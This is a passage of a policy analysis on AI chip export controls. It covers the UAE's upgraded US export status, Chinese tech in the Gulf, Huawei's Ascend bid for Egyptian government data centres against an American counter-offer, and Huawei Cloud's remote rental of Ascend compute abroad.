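BIS sorts countries into groups that help determine which exports need a licence. On 10 July 2026 it moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which gets the most favourable treatment, and removed it from two groups for countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons. The rule was published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

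Apart from the UAE, Group A:5 consists of NATO members and other close partners. The UAE is the only member outside the multilateral export control regimes, Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported. In its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS cited the country's status as a major defence partner and its support for the American strikes on Iran that began in February.

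The new group does not by itself let AI chips into the UAE without a licence, as the law firm Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* explains. BIS normally does not enforce its licence requirement for the most powerful chips against A:5 countries, but it made an exception for the UAE. Another law firm's note, Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, corrects press reports that had described the country as free of licensing. Shipments still need a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list:

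- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, are on it, but state-owned companies and government contractors are not.
- G42 and its cloud company Core42 are on it until 6 April 2027.
- Eight American companies are on it with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Other companies can ask to join. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS considers American security and foreign policy interests, along with the applicant's ability to comply and its record. BIS could presumably reject a company for using Huawei hardware, although the rule does not explicitly ban its use.

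For the companies on the list, the rule greatly loosens American control. When G42 needed a licence, BIS could limit the number of chips and attach new conditions to each approval. G42 can now import chips without applying for a licence, and the rule sets no maximum. The conditions of the 2025 licence presumably still cover chips that G42 bought under it, but the rule does not extend them to new shipments.

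BIS kept some influence by requiring G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or reapply to stay on the list. BIS does not define the phrase. If it means moving the companies' legal home to the United States, American authorities would gain much more direct power over them.

Approved companies also remain subject to the controls in part 744 of the EAR, which depend on who uses an item and for what. Morrison Foerster describes the November 2026 rule on remote access as a control of this kind. So G42 would probably still need a licence for new chips if it wanted to rent a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company.

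The approved list does not give Huawei a legal route to Emirati buyers either. BIS regards the 910C as an advanced computing item subject to the EAR, and even a ministry on the list would probably need a licence to import one, because Huawei makes the chip and the list does not lift the Entity List restrictions in part 744. On BIS's reading, GP10 would also apply.

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that the administration significantly relaxed its controls and that it is unclear what the United States received in return. BIS points to the UAE's renewed promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. When the first authorisation came, the UAE's ambassador also linked chips and investment in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (Al Otaiba, 2025).

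Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the upgrade will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His company benefits from the change, but he may be right if easier access keeps the UAE committed to American suppliers and their security practices. Even then, the United States now has less flexible leverage. BIS could once delay a single shipment over a minor problem, but its main remaining threat against G42 is to remove the company from the list, which could also disrupt the American companies that depend on G42's data centres.

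Saudi Arabia received no such upgrade and remains in Country Group D:4. The November 2026 rule restored the licence requirement for advanced chips going to that group, so Humain still needs permission to receive them.

### Chinese technology in the Gulf

Chinese companies remain active in most other parts of the Gulf's digital economy. Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, reports that the China Tracker database contains dozens of agreements involving Chinese technology companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018. The US-funded Middle East Broadcasting Networks (MBN) produces the database and runs Alhurra, the Arabic news outlet that published the article. Much of the activity is in surveillance and smart-city projects.

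The largest contract with a published value is a $206 million joint venture by SenseTime, a Hong Kong-based facial recognition company, in 2022. Lee concludes that Chinese involvement is broader than it is deep. That conclusion suits MBN's funder. Many deals in the tracker also have no published terms, and companies sometimes sign agreements they never carry out. Still, the disclosed sums are well below the roughly $1 billion of chips that Washington authorised for each of two Gulf companies in one day.

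SenseTime supplied AI surveillance systems for Riyadh Season, Saudi Arabia's main entertainment festival. It has announced a regional research headquarters in the UAE, according to a January 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

Saudi Arabia has signed smart-city cooperation agreements with Huawei, ByteDance and Lenovo to help plan and run its cities, according to *Saudi Arabia signs construction, smart-city deals with Chinese firms* (Chang, 2026). The housing and construction agreements signed on the same trip were worth $507 million, but that sum covers building work and is a poor measure of spending on technology.

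Huawei also remains a major telecoms supplier. In September 2026 it took on network work with TAWAL, a Saudi company that owns mobile phone towers, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. Its offer at LEAP combined AI clusters with 5G equipment, routers and optical networks, so Huawei may try to sell the others to a customer for one.

Judging by announcements, cloud computing is growing fastest. BytePlus, ByteDance's cloud business for companies, is building its first physical cloud infrastructure in the Middle East with the Saudi operator Mobily, according to Warner (2026), in *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia*. Mubasher's *Mobily, BytePlus announce $120–150mn cloud investment in Saudi Arabia* puts the investment at $120–150 million. Tencent's cloud business has a licence to serve Saudi government and financial clients, Warner reports, and Tencent has been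 preparing a data centre in Riyadh, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Tencent Deepens Digital Footprint in Saudi Arabia to Support Smart Transformation*.

The Saudi government has welcomed investment from Chinese technology firms. According to the communications ministry (MCIT), its minister named ByteDance, Lenovo and Tencent as investors in the country, which plans 6.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2034. *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026) quotes a senior Saudi official praising a "great wave" of innovation from China.

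### Can a country buy chips from one side and everything else from the other?

So far the Gulf states have managed to use both American suppliers and Huawei, because American conditions apply to particular companies rather than whole countries, and an Nvidia cluster still works near a Chinese phone mast. Humain can refuse Huawei's servers while the Saudi housing ministry's development company hires Huawei for its smart cities.

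The arrangement also fits the way Gulf governments divide their foreign relations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that deep economic ties with China make these governments less willing to side with the United States outside core security matters, such as buying weapons. The United States has come close to treating AI chips as a core security matter. For the UAE, BIS eased controls on chips, military goods and satellites in a single rule.

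The UAE nearly meets the strict definition of belonging to an American supply bloc for AI chips, since it relies on American accelerators and its main AI company has accepted American terms. Saudi Arabia's case is less clear because Humain's promise does not bind SDAIA. Neither country belongs to an American bloc for technology as a whole.

Washington could try to extend its conditions to telecoms, but it would probably meet more resistance. In December 2021 the UAE suspended talks over American F-35 fighter jets, in which Huawei's role in the Emirati 5G network was one of the sticking points. Replacing a national phone network is expensive and disruptive, whereas Humain gave up very little by promising not to buy chips that Huawei could barely supply. A Gulf company that already ran thousands of Ascends would find the same promise much harder to make.

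Beijing could also object to Gulf companies excluding Huawei. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law might in theory apply to a company that drops Huawei to satisfy Washington, but China does not appear to have punished G42 or Humain. It has good reason to be cautious, since Chinese companies do so much other business in the Gulf.

The division is least stable in cloud computing, where Chinese companies increasingly need AI chips of their own. BIS enforces its licence requirement against companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, so BytePlus would struggle to get Nvidia's best chips for Riyadh. BytePlus has not said publicly which accelerators, if any, it will use there. If it chose Ascends, Chinese AI chips would be operating in Saudi Arabia even though neither Humain nor the government had bought any.

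## Egypt: a Huawei bid for government data centres and an American counter-offer

Egypt had less to lose than the Gulf states from buying Huawei's chips, because it had no comparable order of American chips waiting for approval. In August 2026 Huawei bid to supply about 2,000 Ascend chips for Egyptian government data centres, and the US State Department began organising a rival offer. Two weeks after the bid became public, Egypt announced a much larger data centre using Nvidia technology. The two projects may be unrelated, and it is unclear whether Egypt has awarded the government tender.

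### What Huawei offered

Huawei submitted its bid in August, according to Al-Monitor's *Xi makes first Egypt visit in decade* (2026). Bloomberg revealed it on 26 August, citing tender documents and people familiar with the matter. An Arabic version of the story, الاقتصادية's *هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك*, gives the main terms:

- 1,408 Ascend 950 chips for a cloud service that would train AI models
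- 600 more chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for two clusters that would run finished models
- a plan to build the infrastructure in 12 months

*Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (Stan, 2026) identifies the newer chip as the 950DT, the version with faster memory. A year earlier Huawei had offered the Gulf states only its second-best model.

A completed sale would have been the first known export of Ascend chips, and of Huawei's most advanced ones. Huawei's Eric Xu acknowledged some foreign deliveries the following month but named no customers. Huawei could probably have filled the order despite its shortage, since the 1,408 chips were about 0.4% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expected it to make in 2026. The 12-month schedule would also have given it time to start volume production.

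The data centres would serve military, surveillance and other government uses. Huawei's partner in the bid was iFlytek, a Chinese maker of surveillance technology that has been on the US Entity List since 2019. According to الاقتصادية, the companies offered to identify vehicles and people using a national population database, and to combine this with other monitoring systems in a platform that gives a "panoramic view of the city on one screen". A slide in their 102-page presentation showed the badge of China's Ministry of Public Security among examples of video applications.

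Later commentary, including *US-China AI Rivalry Escalates in Egypt* (2026) and Adeli's *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (2026), mentions the civil registry. Both seem to draw on the website Modern Diplomacy, so they are not independent confirmation. The claim is still plausible because a system that identifies people needs official records to match them against.

BIS's May 2025 guidance covers both models, so an Egyptian ministry that bought them would have taken a legal risk. It is unclear whether American officials raised this with Egyptian officials. Egypt has less to lose from the guidance than a company like G42, whose business depends on Nvidia chips, but it receives American military aid and has other reasons to avoid a dispute.

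### The bid in Nvidia equivalents

Total processing performance (TPP), the US measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations, gives a rough conversion. A 950 scores 8,000 and a 910B about 5,120, so the total depends on which chips Huawei would supply for the two inference clusters:

- All 950s: 2,008 × 8,000 = 16.1 million
- 950s for training and 910Bs for inference: (1,408 × 8,000) + (600 × 5,120) = 14.3 million

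Dividing each total by the TPP of an Nvidia chip gives the number of Nvidia chips with the same score.

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Equivalent if all are 950s | Equivalent with 600 910Bs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 1,020 | about 910 |
| B300 | 54,000 | about 300 | about 270 |
| Rubin | about 140,000 | about 115 | about 100 |

Bloomberg likewise compared the bid's computing power to that of a few hundred of Nvidia's most powerful commercially available chips. In November 2025, Washington allowed two Gulf companies to each buy more than a hundred times as much.

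TPP overstates the practical gap because it uses each chip's best score, and the B300 gets its best score with 4-bit numbers. Developers more often train with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. At 8 bits, a B300 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second, so 2,008 Ascend 950s would match about 450 B300s. The bid looks better still for running chatbots, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth. If every chip were a 950DT, the order would have as much bandwidth as about 1,000 B300s.

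What could the training cluster train? Its 1,408 chips could in theory perform about 1.4 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second. If software kept them busy 30% of the time, they would manage about 4.2 × 10^17. A standard estimate of the work needed to train a language model is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

The tokens are those in the training data. For a model built from "experts", only the parameters it uses for each token count.

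| Training run | Operations | Time on Huawei's cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | about 1 × 10^23 | under 3 days |
| DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024 (37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens) | about 3.3 × 10^24 | about 3 months |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | about 6.3 × 10^24 | about 6 months |
| The scale that leading laboratories had passed by 2025 | 10^26 | more than 7 years |

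Egypt could therefore train a useful Arabic model from scratch, but not one that competes with the leading laboratories' models. The 30% figure is an assumption and may be too high, since even DeepSeek failed to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and an Egyptian ministry would have much less experience. The ministry would more likely adapt an open Chinese model with Egyptian data, or train smaller models to recognise faces and number plates, and the cluster would have ample compute for either.

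Washington probably objects because the bid would give Huawei a showcase abroad and place Chinese suppliers inside Egypt's military and security systems, not because Egypt might build a frontier model. Adeli argues that the company supplying the chips may go on to provide the software, maintenance, cybersecurity and next generation of hardware. Even a small first order could therefore matter, though Egypt would depend less on Huawei if it also ran a large Nvidia cluster.

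The price of the bid is not public. Adeli expects Huawei to be faster and probably cheaper than any American alternative. Sellers in China were quoting roughly $35,000 for a 950DT in September, so 2,008 chips would cost about $70 million at that price. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 per B300, enough B300s to match their total 8-bit speed would cost about $18 million, and enough to match their total memory bandwidth would cost about $40 million. Huawei would need to give a large discount to win on the price of computing alone. But it was also offering a quick schedule and ready-made surveillance software, and it needs American permission to ship the chips only if BIS's reading of the law is correct.

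### The State Department's consortium

When the Trump administration learned of the bid, the State Department contacted companies including Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about forming a consortium to compete with it, according to الاقتصادية. Microsoft declined to comment, and the two chipmakers did not respond to Bloomberg. This may have been the first time the United States and China competed directly for a government AI data centre.

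Bloomberg had reported only talks about assembling an American offer, but later accounts describe the offer as already made. An AFP report published by Estado de Minas, *Egito pretende construir centro de dados de IA de US$ 1 bilhão* (2026), says Washington presented a competing proposal, and Lee writes that it responded with a rival offer. There is no public evidence that the three companies submitted a bid, agreed on a price or even formed the consortium.

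Any American offer would also have needed a US licence, which AI chips bound for Egypt have required since 2023. The administration could use the licence to set conditions. It is unclear which uses the American companies would have supported, or whether Washington would have ruled any out. If Washington had refused to support surveillance, it would have been asking Egypt to give up part of what the tender was for.

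Egypt had not been a traditional target market for American AI companies or a priority in the administration's AI diplomacy. A State Department spokesperson described it as one of dozens of countries in talks with Washington about American AI. The spokesperson was probably playing down the contest, but some of those talks may have begun before Huawei's bid.

### Xi Jinping's visit

Xi arrived in Cairo on 1 September for a three-day state visit, his first to Egypt since 2016. The day before, *مصر.. ساحة تنافس بين الصين وأميركا في الذكاء الاصطناعي* (الفقي, 2026) reported that Egypt was still studying Huawei's proposal. The visit would have been a natural occasion to announce an award. Xi and President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi promised closer cooperation on AI and technology but signed no agreement on it, according to Estado de Minas.

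That is weak evidence against Huawei. Egypt may not have finished evaluating the bids, and al-Sisi may not have wanted to choose a Chinese supplier publicly while Washington was preparing its own offer.

Around the end of the visit, Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindi, met the data-centre company Heka Data and a consortium of American developers. The meeting, which السيد (2026) reported on 3 September in *تحالف أمريكي يخطط لإقامة منطقة متكاملة لمراكز البيانات والذكاء الاصطناعي في مصر*, was about building a zone for very large data centres. Telecompaper's *Egypt meets Heka Data and US consortium over integrated data centre* also describes the Americans as data-centre developers, so they were probably not the State Department's consortium, which was to consist of chipmakers and Microsoft.

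### The 200-megawatt Nvidia project

On 8 September three companies agreed to set up Africa Data Centres Egypt, and the minister announced the project the next day. Vodafone Business will bring cloud services and corporate customers, and the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric will handle power and construction. Cassava Technologies, which was Nvidia's first cloud partner in Africa, will operate the data centres. None of the three companies is American, so the American part of the project is mainly the chips.

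The widely quoted 200 megawatts and $1 billion describe the finished project and depend on a later expansion. Tanner reports in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt* that the communications ministry expects 20 megawatts over the first three years and $200 million of foreign direct investment. Even the first phase would be much larger than Huawei's whole bid, which would need about 3 megawatts if each Ascend 950 drew about 1.5 kilowatts, as the 910C does in Huawei's CloudMatrix.

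Williams (2026), in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*, found no publicly reported construction milestones or customer contracts for the project by 7 November. Cassava had promised Nvidia capacity in South Africa by June 2025 but began installing it only in March 2026. Egypt has also had electricity shortages for years. However, Vodacom's Egyptian unit will invest in the joint venture, according to TechCentral's *Egypt's biggest data centre will have Vodacom money behind it* (2026).

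### Does the project replace the tender?

Huawei's bid and Africa Data Centres Egypt appear to be separate projects, though no public statement confirms this. Huawei was answering a government tender for specific military, security and civilian systems. Africa Data Centres Egypt is a commercial venture that plans to rent out computing power and expects foreign investment. Its first phase will take three years, while Huawei proposed to finish in one.

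The Nvidia project could still take over some of the work. In *Launch of Egypt’s First National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Factory*, Cassava Technologies lists government entities among the beneficiaries and promises to store and process their data inside Egypt. A civilian ministry could rent Nvidia chips there. The armed forces would probably be more reluctant to put their systems in a data centre shared with commercial customers.

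Egypt has room for both the Huawei and American offers, because it plans five to seven very large data centres over the next four to five years (Whitehead, 2026, *Egypt Plans Up to Seven ‘Mega Data Centres’, Targets Exports by 2030*). In June, before Huawei's bid was reported, the telecoms regulator licensed one of these, a $400 million project by the Egyptian group Hassan Allam (Whitehead, 2026, *Egypt's NTRA Licenses $400 Million Hassan Allam Data Centre*). In November, the American company Aedan Looking Glass and the Saudi-backed developer Magnom Properties announced another, a $750 million AI data centre in Egypt's new capital (XOL Africa, 2026, *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital*).

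The tender's outcome remains unknown. Egypt may have chosen a supplier without announcing it, cancelled the tender, or left it open. Huawei was still exploring the Egyptian market in September, according to The Straits Times.

### What $1 billion would buy

Filling a 200-megawatt data centre with current Nvidia chips would cost more than $1 billion. A GB300 needs about two kilowatts, so 200 megawatts could power at most 100,000 of them. Reuters' estimate of roughly $1 billion for 35,000 chips implies about $29,000 each, and Epoch AI assumes $40,000 for the similar B300. At those prices, the chips alone would cost $2.9 billion to $4 billion. If cooling and other equipment used a quarter of the power, they would cost $2.1 billion to $3 billion, because the site could run fewer chips.

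The first phase has the same problem on a smaller scale. The ministry expects $200 million of foreign investment, but filling 20 megawatts would take up to 10,000 chips and cost $290 million to $400 million, or $215 million to $300 million after allowing for cooling.

That sum is closer to the cost of a building. A common industry rule of thumb is about $10 million per megawatt for the building, power and cooling, excluding chips. At that rate, $200 million would pay for the first 20 megawatts, but the full site would cost $2 billion. Construction may be cheaper in Egypt, and the ministry's figures cover only foreign direct investment, so they may leave out bank loans and Elsewedy's own money.

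The project may also contain fewer Nvidia chips than its size suggests. Tanner reports that Vodafone and Cassava signed a separate agreement for the AI data centre, which is one part of the project. The rest could hold ordinary servers. Neither company appears to have said how many accelerators it will install or who will pay for them. But $20 million, a tenth of the first phase's investment, would buy 500 B300s, which would have more total 8-bit speed than the chips in Huawei's bid.

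### Did Huawei lose, or did its bid bring in a larger offer?

Lee treats the Nvidia announcement as a defeat for China, as the title *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* suggests. Xi left without a signed agreement on AI, and within a week Egypt announced a project many times larger than Huawei's that uses American chips. If Egypt put its money and scarce electricity into that project, it would have less need for Huawei's. But this reading assumes the two projects were competing, and Huawei may still win the tender.

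The bid arguably benefited Egypt even if Huawei never delivers a chip. Washington had given Egypt little attention, but an offer of about 2,000 Ascend chips was enough to make the State Department call three of America's largest technology companies. Other governments could conclude that inviting Huawei to bid is an easy way to get American attention.

There is good evidence that the bid drew attention, but only weak evidence that it produced the Nvidia project. Only 13 days passed between Bloomberg's report and the signing, and three companies rarely negotiate a joint venture of this size so quickly. In March 2025, Cassava had also announced plans to extend its Nvidia service from South Africa to several countries, including Egypt. The project was probably in preparation before Huawei bid, although the contest may have encouraged Egypt to announce it sooner or on a larger scale.

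The tender's result would be the most useful evidence of whether Huawei had lost out to the American offer. Huawei would have lost if Egypt chose an American supplier for the same military and surveillance systems, or cancelled the tender and moved the work to the Nvidia site. If Egypt gave Huawei the contract, the Nvidia project would look like an addition to Huawei's work.

Records of the joint venture's negotiations would help more with the second question. A draft agreement from before August would show that the bid did not cause the project. New American financing, a licence granted unusually fast after the bid, or a firm offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft on terms that similar countries without a Huawei bid could not get would suggest that the bid helped. If the licence conditions included a promise by Egypt to exclude Ascend chips, that would mean Washington had offered the larger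 project partly to keep Huawei out.

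## Renting Ascend computing from abroad through Huawei Cloud

Malaysia and Egypt were considering importing Ascend chips, but foreign customers can also use the chips by sending work over the internet to a data centre in China. Huawei Cloud offered this remote access to a few potential customers in 2025 and opened its newest such service to customers abroad on 30 November 2026.

### What a foreign customer rents

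The simplest option is to buy a model's output. Huawei Cloud's customer guide *ModelArts Service Selection* describes a service that runs ready-made models such as DeepSeek's. The customer's program sends a prompt, and a chip in Huawei's data centre runs the model to produce the answer. Huawei can charge by the token, and the customer does not need to know anything about the chip.

A customer that wants to train its own model can rent whole servers by the month or year. Its engineers log in remotely and install their own software, so they have to move their code from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN. Customers who buy only model output avoid this work because Huawei has already adapted the models. The software gap makes Ascend chips hard to sell, but it is therefore a much smaller obstacle to selling model output.

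### From CloudMatrix to the Ascend 950

In July 2025 Huawei offered foreign customers remote access to a CloudMatrix 384 because it had too few of these systems to export any, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market*. One system has the rated speed of about 300 H100s. No customer has publicly accepted the offer.

That September, Huawei launched a service that sells the output of AI models running on CloudMatrix systems. Huawei Cloud claimed that each card ran models three to four times as fast as Nvidia's H20. The H20 is a weak basis for comparison because Nvidia limited its arithmetic speed to comply with US export rules for China. By January 2026, the service was running in Hong Kong with several open models, according to Huawei Cloud (2026).

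The Ascend 950 service, which opened in China on 30 September 2026 and abroad two months later, links up to 1,024 chips. According to Huawei figures reported in TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026), a full cluster can perform up to 1 quintillion (10^18) 8-bit operations per second, or twice as many 4-bit ones. The 8-bit figure is simply one chip's rated speed multiplied by 1,024, and it matches the combined speed of about 520 H100s.

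Huawei also advertises 256 terabytes of shared memory, or 250 gigabytes per chip. Each 950DT has only 144 gigabytes of its own memory, so the total probably includes slower memory attached to the servers' ordinary processors.

According to TechNode, Huawei claims that the service can sustain a training run for 40 days, recover from a failure within 10 minutes and produce 20% more tokens than its previous generation. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on one full cluster would take about four months if software kept the chips busy 30% of the time.

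Huawei does not appear to have published a price for overseas customers, so it is unclear whether the service is cheaper than renting Nvidia chips.

### Where the chips are

Huawei does not appear to have announced where the hardware for the overseas service is either, but it is probably in China, since the known Ascend 950 clusters are all on the mainland. Huawei and the Shanghai branch of the state operator China Telecom opened one for up to 1,024 chips in September, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

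Huawei and several other Chinese companies built another cluster specifically for foreign customers. It began operating in mid-November in Shantou, a port city in Guangdong province, beside a station where China Telecom's undersea cables come ashore. Users abroad send their data to Shantou and get the results back, an arrangement known as "token export". A local company, Guangdong Tianyima Information Industry, operates the cluster. It is unclear whether Huawei Cloud's own service uses it.

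The Shantou project cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million). At September's price of 250,000 yuan for a 950DT, that would buy at most 4,000 chips. If half the money went to the building, networking and other equipment, the cluster would have about 2,000 chips, the same number Huawei offered Egypt.

Some older Ascend chips have probably moved from mainland China to Hong Kong. The output service runs only on Huawei's own type of chip, and the customer guide lists Hong Kong as its only location. Huawei Cloud (2025) also provided software there for a chip it calls the Snt9b23, apparently the 910C. US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so under those rules these chips have not left China.

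The guide lists Riyadh as the only place outside China where customers can rent one type of AI server, which comes with either Huawei's Ascend chips or GPUs. Some Ascends may therefore already be running there, but the guide does not list chips by city, so Riyadh may have only GPUs.

### Huawei Cloud's other locations

Huawei Cloud had 93 availability zones in 33 regions, including those in China, by October 2024, according to Huawei Cloud's *Cloud Expo Asia 2024* (2024). A zone is one or more data centres with their own power supply. Huawei says 18 of the zones are in its Asia-Pacific network, which serves Singapore, Thailand, Hong Kong and Indonesia, among others. These figures cover ordinary cloud computing and do not show where Huawei has installed accelerators.

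Several announcements suggest that Huawei is adding AI computing at these sites. In December 2025, it planned to offer local AI computing in Türkiye by early 2026, according to Huawei Cloud's *Press Releases*. In August 2026, it upgraded its local cloud in Nigeria to run AI agents. It is unclear which chips either country received.

In July 2026, Huawei Cloud (2026) announced that a package including its AI cluster service was "Now Available for Thailand", two months before the Ascend 950 version began commercial operation even in China. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that any 950s are installed in Bangkok. It may mean only that Thai customers can order the service.

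Huawei has been more open about Latin America. In June 2026 Mark Chen, president of Huawei Cloud Latin America, confirmed that the company was studying whether to run its newest Ascend chips in its services there. He gave no timeline and said the 950 family was "still in the early stages" of deployment in China (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

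In October Huawei Cloud presented its AI infrastructure at a summit in Brazil and announced four priorities for getting Brazilian companies to adopt AI, according to its *Press Releases*. Huawei Cloud does not appear to have announced any Ascend installation in the region since Chen's interview. Brazilian customers can presumably use the service that opened on 30 November, but they would be connecting to it from the other side of the world.

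### Renting, hosting and buying compared

| | Chips stay in China | Chips in a Huawei data centre abroad | Chips sold to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Tens of milliseconds from Southeast Asia, at least 180 from Brazil | Often under 20 milliseconds within the country | Lowest, if the chips are on site |
| Data control | Data go to China, where Huawei runs the machines under Chinese law | Data can stay in the country, but Huawei still runs the machines | The customer runs the machines and can disconnect them from the internet |
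| US export law | No chip crosses a border; whether renting is "use" under GP10 is unsettled | In BIS's view, shipping the chips needs a licence, and anyone who houses or services them risks breaching GP10 | The buyer itself risks breaching GP10 |
| Who can switch it off | Huawei, at once, or the Chinese government through Huawei | Huawei remotely, or the host government by closing the site | The customer; Huawei can withhold repairs and updates |

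Distance sets a minimum delay, because a round trip over 100 kilometres of fibre takes a signal about one millisecond. São Paulo is about 18,000 kilometres from southern China, so the delay would be at least about 180 milliseconds. A chatbot's users would hardly notice this, since the model often takes longer than that to begin its answer, but it would be a problem for a factory robot or a live voice translator.

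Training is even less sensitive to distance. The chips exchange results inside the data centre, and only the training data have to cross the ocean. A 100-terabyte dataset would take about 22 hours to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

Control over data is a harder problem. Huawei Cloud offers Thai customers secure zones where they hold their own encryption keys, and says its administrators cannot see the data there. Encryption can protect stored files, but a chip ordinarily has to work on decrypted data, so customers must trust Huawei's hardware and software to keep the administrators out. China's National Intelligence Law also requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work, so a government that avoids Amazon because of the US Cloud Act would have much the same reason to avoid Huawei Cloud.

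Huawei also offers an arrangement between hosting Ascend chips itself and selling them. Huawei Cloud's *Managing CloudPond NPU Resources for Lite Server* explains how a customer can use Huawei's cloud to manage Ascend chips in CloudPond, a small Huawei installation outside its main data centres. If the installation is on the customer's premises, the data can stay there, but the customer still depends on Huawei's management software.

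Huawei is still pursuing outright sales. In November 2025 the head of its South Korean business said the company would start selling AI chips and data-centre systems there in 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Plans 2026 Ascend 950 Sales in South Korea* (2025). No Korean purchase has become public.

### Other Chinese clouds

It is hard to tell whether other Chinese companies rent out Chinese accelerators abroad. UCloud, a smaller provider, added Hygon's accelerators to its public cloud in August 2026, according to TechNode's *UCloud brings Hygon's Tianxi AI accelerators to public cloud* (2026). It is unclear whether customers outside China can use them. Patrick reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have bought Ascend 950PRs. Both companies sell cloud services abroad, but neither is known to use those chips for foreign customers. A customer who buys only a model's output may have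 no way to find out which chips produced it.

Chinese state media are promoting the business. People's Daily Online's *Tokens are China's next goldmine* (2026) describes tokens as a new kind of export, made on servers in China and sold to users overseas. *Can China's "token factories" ease Southeast Asia's compute squeeze?* (富, 2026) features a computing centre in Nanning, a Chinese city near Vietnam. However, exported tokens can be generated on Nvidia chips as well as Chinese ones, so growth in this trade would not by itself show that Ascend was winning customers.

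### Why Huawei rents out scarce chips

Huawei opened the Ascend 950 service to foreign customers two months after Eric Xu said that the company was far from meeting Chinese demand. It can serve them despite the shortage partly because the service can use very few chips. A full cluster of 1,024 chips is less than 0.1% of the Ascends that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei has not said how many chips it has set aside for customers abroad, so those who request many might face a long wait or a refusal.

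Renting is also easier to reverse than exporting. When a foreign contract ends, Huawei can reassign the same chips to a Chinese customer, but it can't get back chips it has shipped to Cairo. If Beijing decided that DeepSeek needed more computing, it could reclaim the rented chips much faster than a factory could make new ones.

The time difference could also let Huawei sell Brazilians some computing that would otherwise stand idle. São Paulo is 11 hours behind Beijing, so its working day falls mostly in the Chinese night, when fewer people in China use chatbots. The arrangement doesn't work for training, which occupies the chips around the clock.

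Shantou is stronger evidence of a commitment to foreign customers than the launch of the cloud service, because its backers paid for hardware meant to serve those customers. Those chips would otherwise be available to Chinese developers. But the operator could still switch to domestic customers if foreign demand fell short or the government asked it to.

### Who can see and stop a rental

Export controls depend on goods crossing borders. Customs officers can open a container of servers, and Malaysia can require a permit before a chip leaves the country. When a company in Kuala Lumpur rents 1,000 chips in Shantou, no chips cross a border for customs to check.

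The customer's own government cannot inspect the hardware either. If Malaysia wanted to know what a local firm was training, it would have to rely on records from the firm or from Huawei. It could require companies to report large rentals, or bar ministries from sending certain data abroad. Such rules help with companies that obey the law but do little to expose one that hides its Huawei Cloud account.

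Huawei knows who pays, how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and it can probably tell training from inference by the pattern of use. It can also refuse a customer or close an account. The Chinese government can demand these records or order Huawei to refuse a customer, while the United States would depend on intelligence or leaks to learn about a rental.

iFlytek's Singapore business, a Huawei customer whose Chinese parent is on the US Entity List, set up computing for training language models in two weeks and then trained for 60 days without interruption, according to Malaysian Business' *Huawei Cloud MaaS grand launch across Asia Pacific*. It is unclear which chips it used or where they were. If they were Ascends in China, no American cloud company had the chance to refuse the customer, which is why such rentals could matter to Washington.

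Each rental contract with Huawei Cloud gives Beijing some of the power that the United States already has over customers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The US government can forbid these companies to serve someone it has sanctioned, and US courts can demand data from them under the CLOUD Act. A government that owns its chips could keep using them for some time after the supplier cut off support, but a customer who rents is harmed as soon as it loses access because it has no hardware to fall back on.

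A provider's power over a customer depends on how easily the customer can leave. A company that buys output from DeepSeek's open models can get the same models from another provider within days, but one that has written its software for CANN and stored its data with Huawei might need months to switch. More than 40 Thai government agencies already use Huawei Cloud, and moving them would be slow even though most of their work probably doesn't use Ascend.

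The most dependent customers would be organisations that American companies already refuse to serve, because they have few alternatives. Beijing could press them hard and lose little. But if it cut off an ordinary commercial customer for political reasons, others would have good reason to move their work elsewhere, just as some governments now avoid American clouds.

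## American policy on supplying third countries, and whether it displaces Huawei

Huawei's appeal to a foreign government depends partly on how easily that government can buy American chips. US policy on these sales has changed several times since January 2025. The Biden administration tried to set national limits on purchases. The Trump administration dropped the limits and began promoting exports, but in November 2026 it added new restrictions on data centres in Southeast Asia and Brazil.

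### The AI Diffusion Rule
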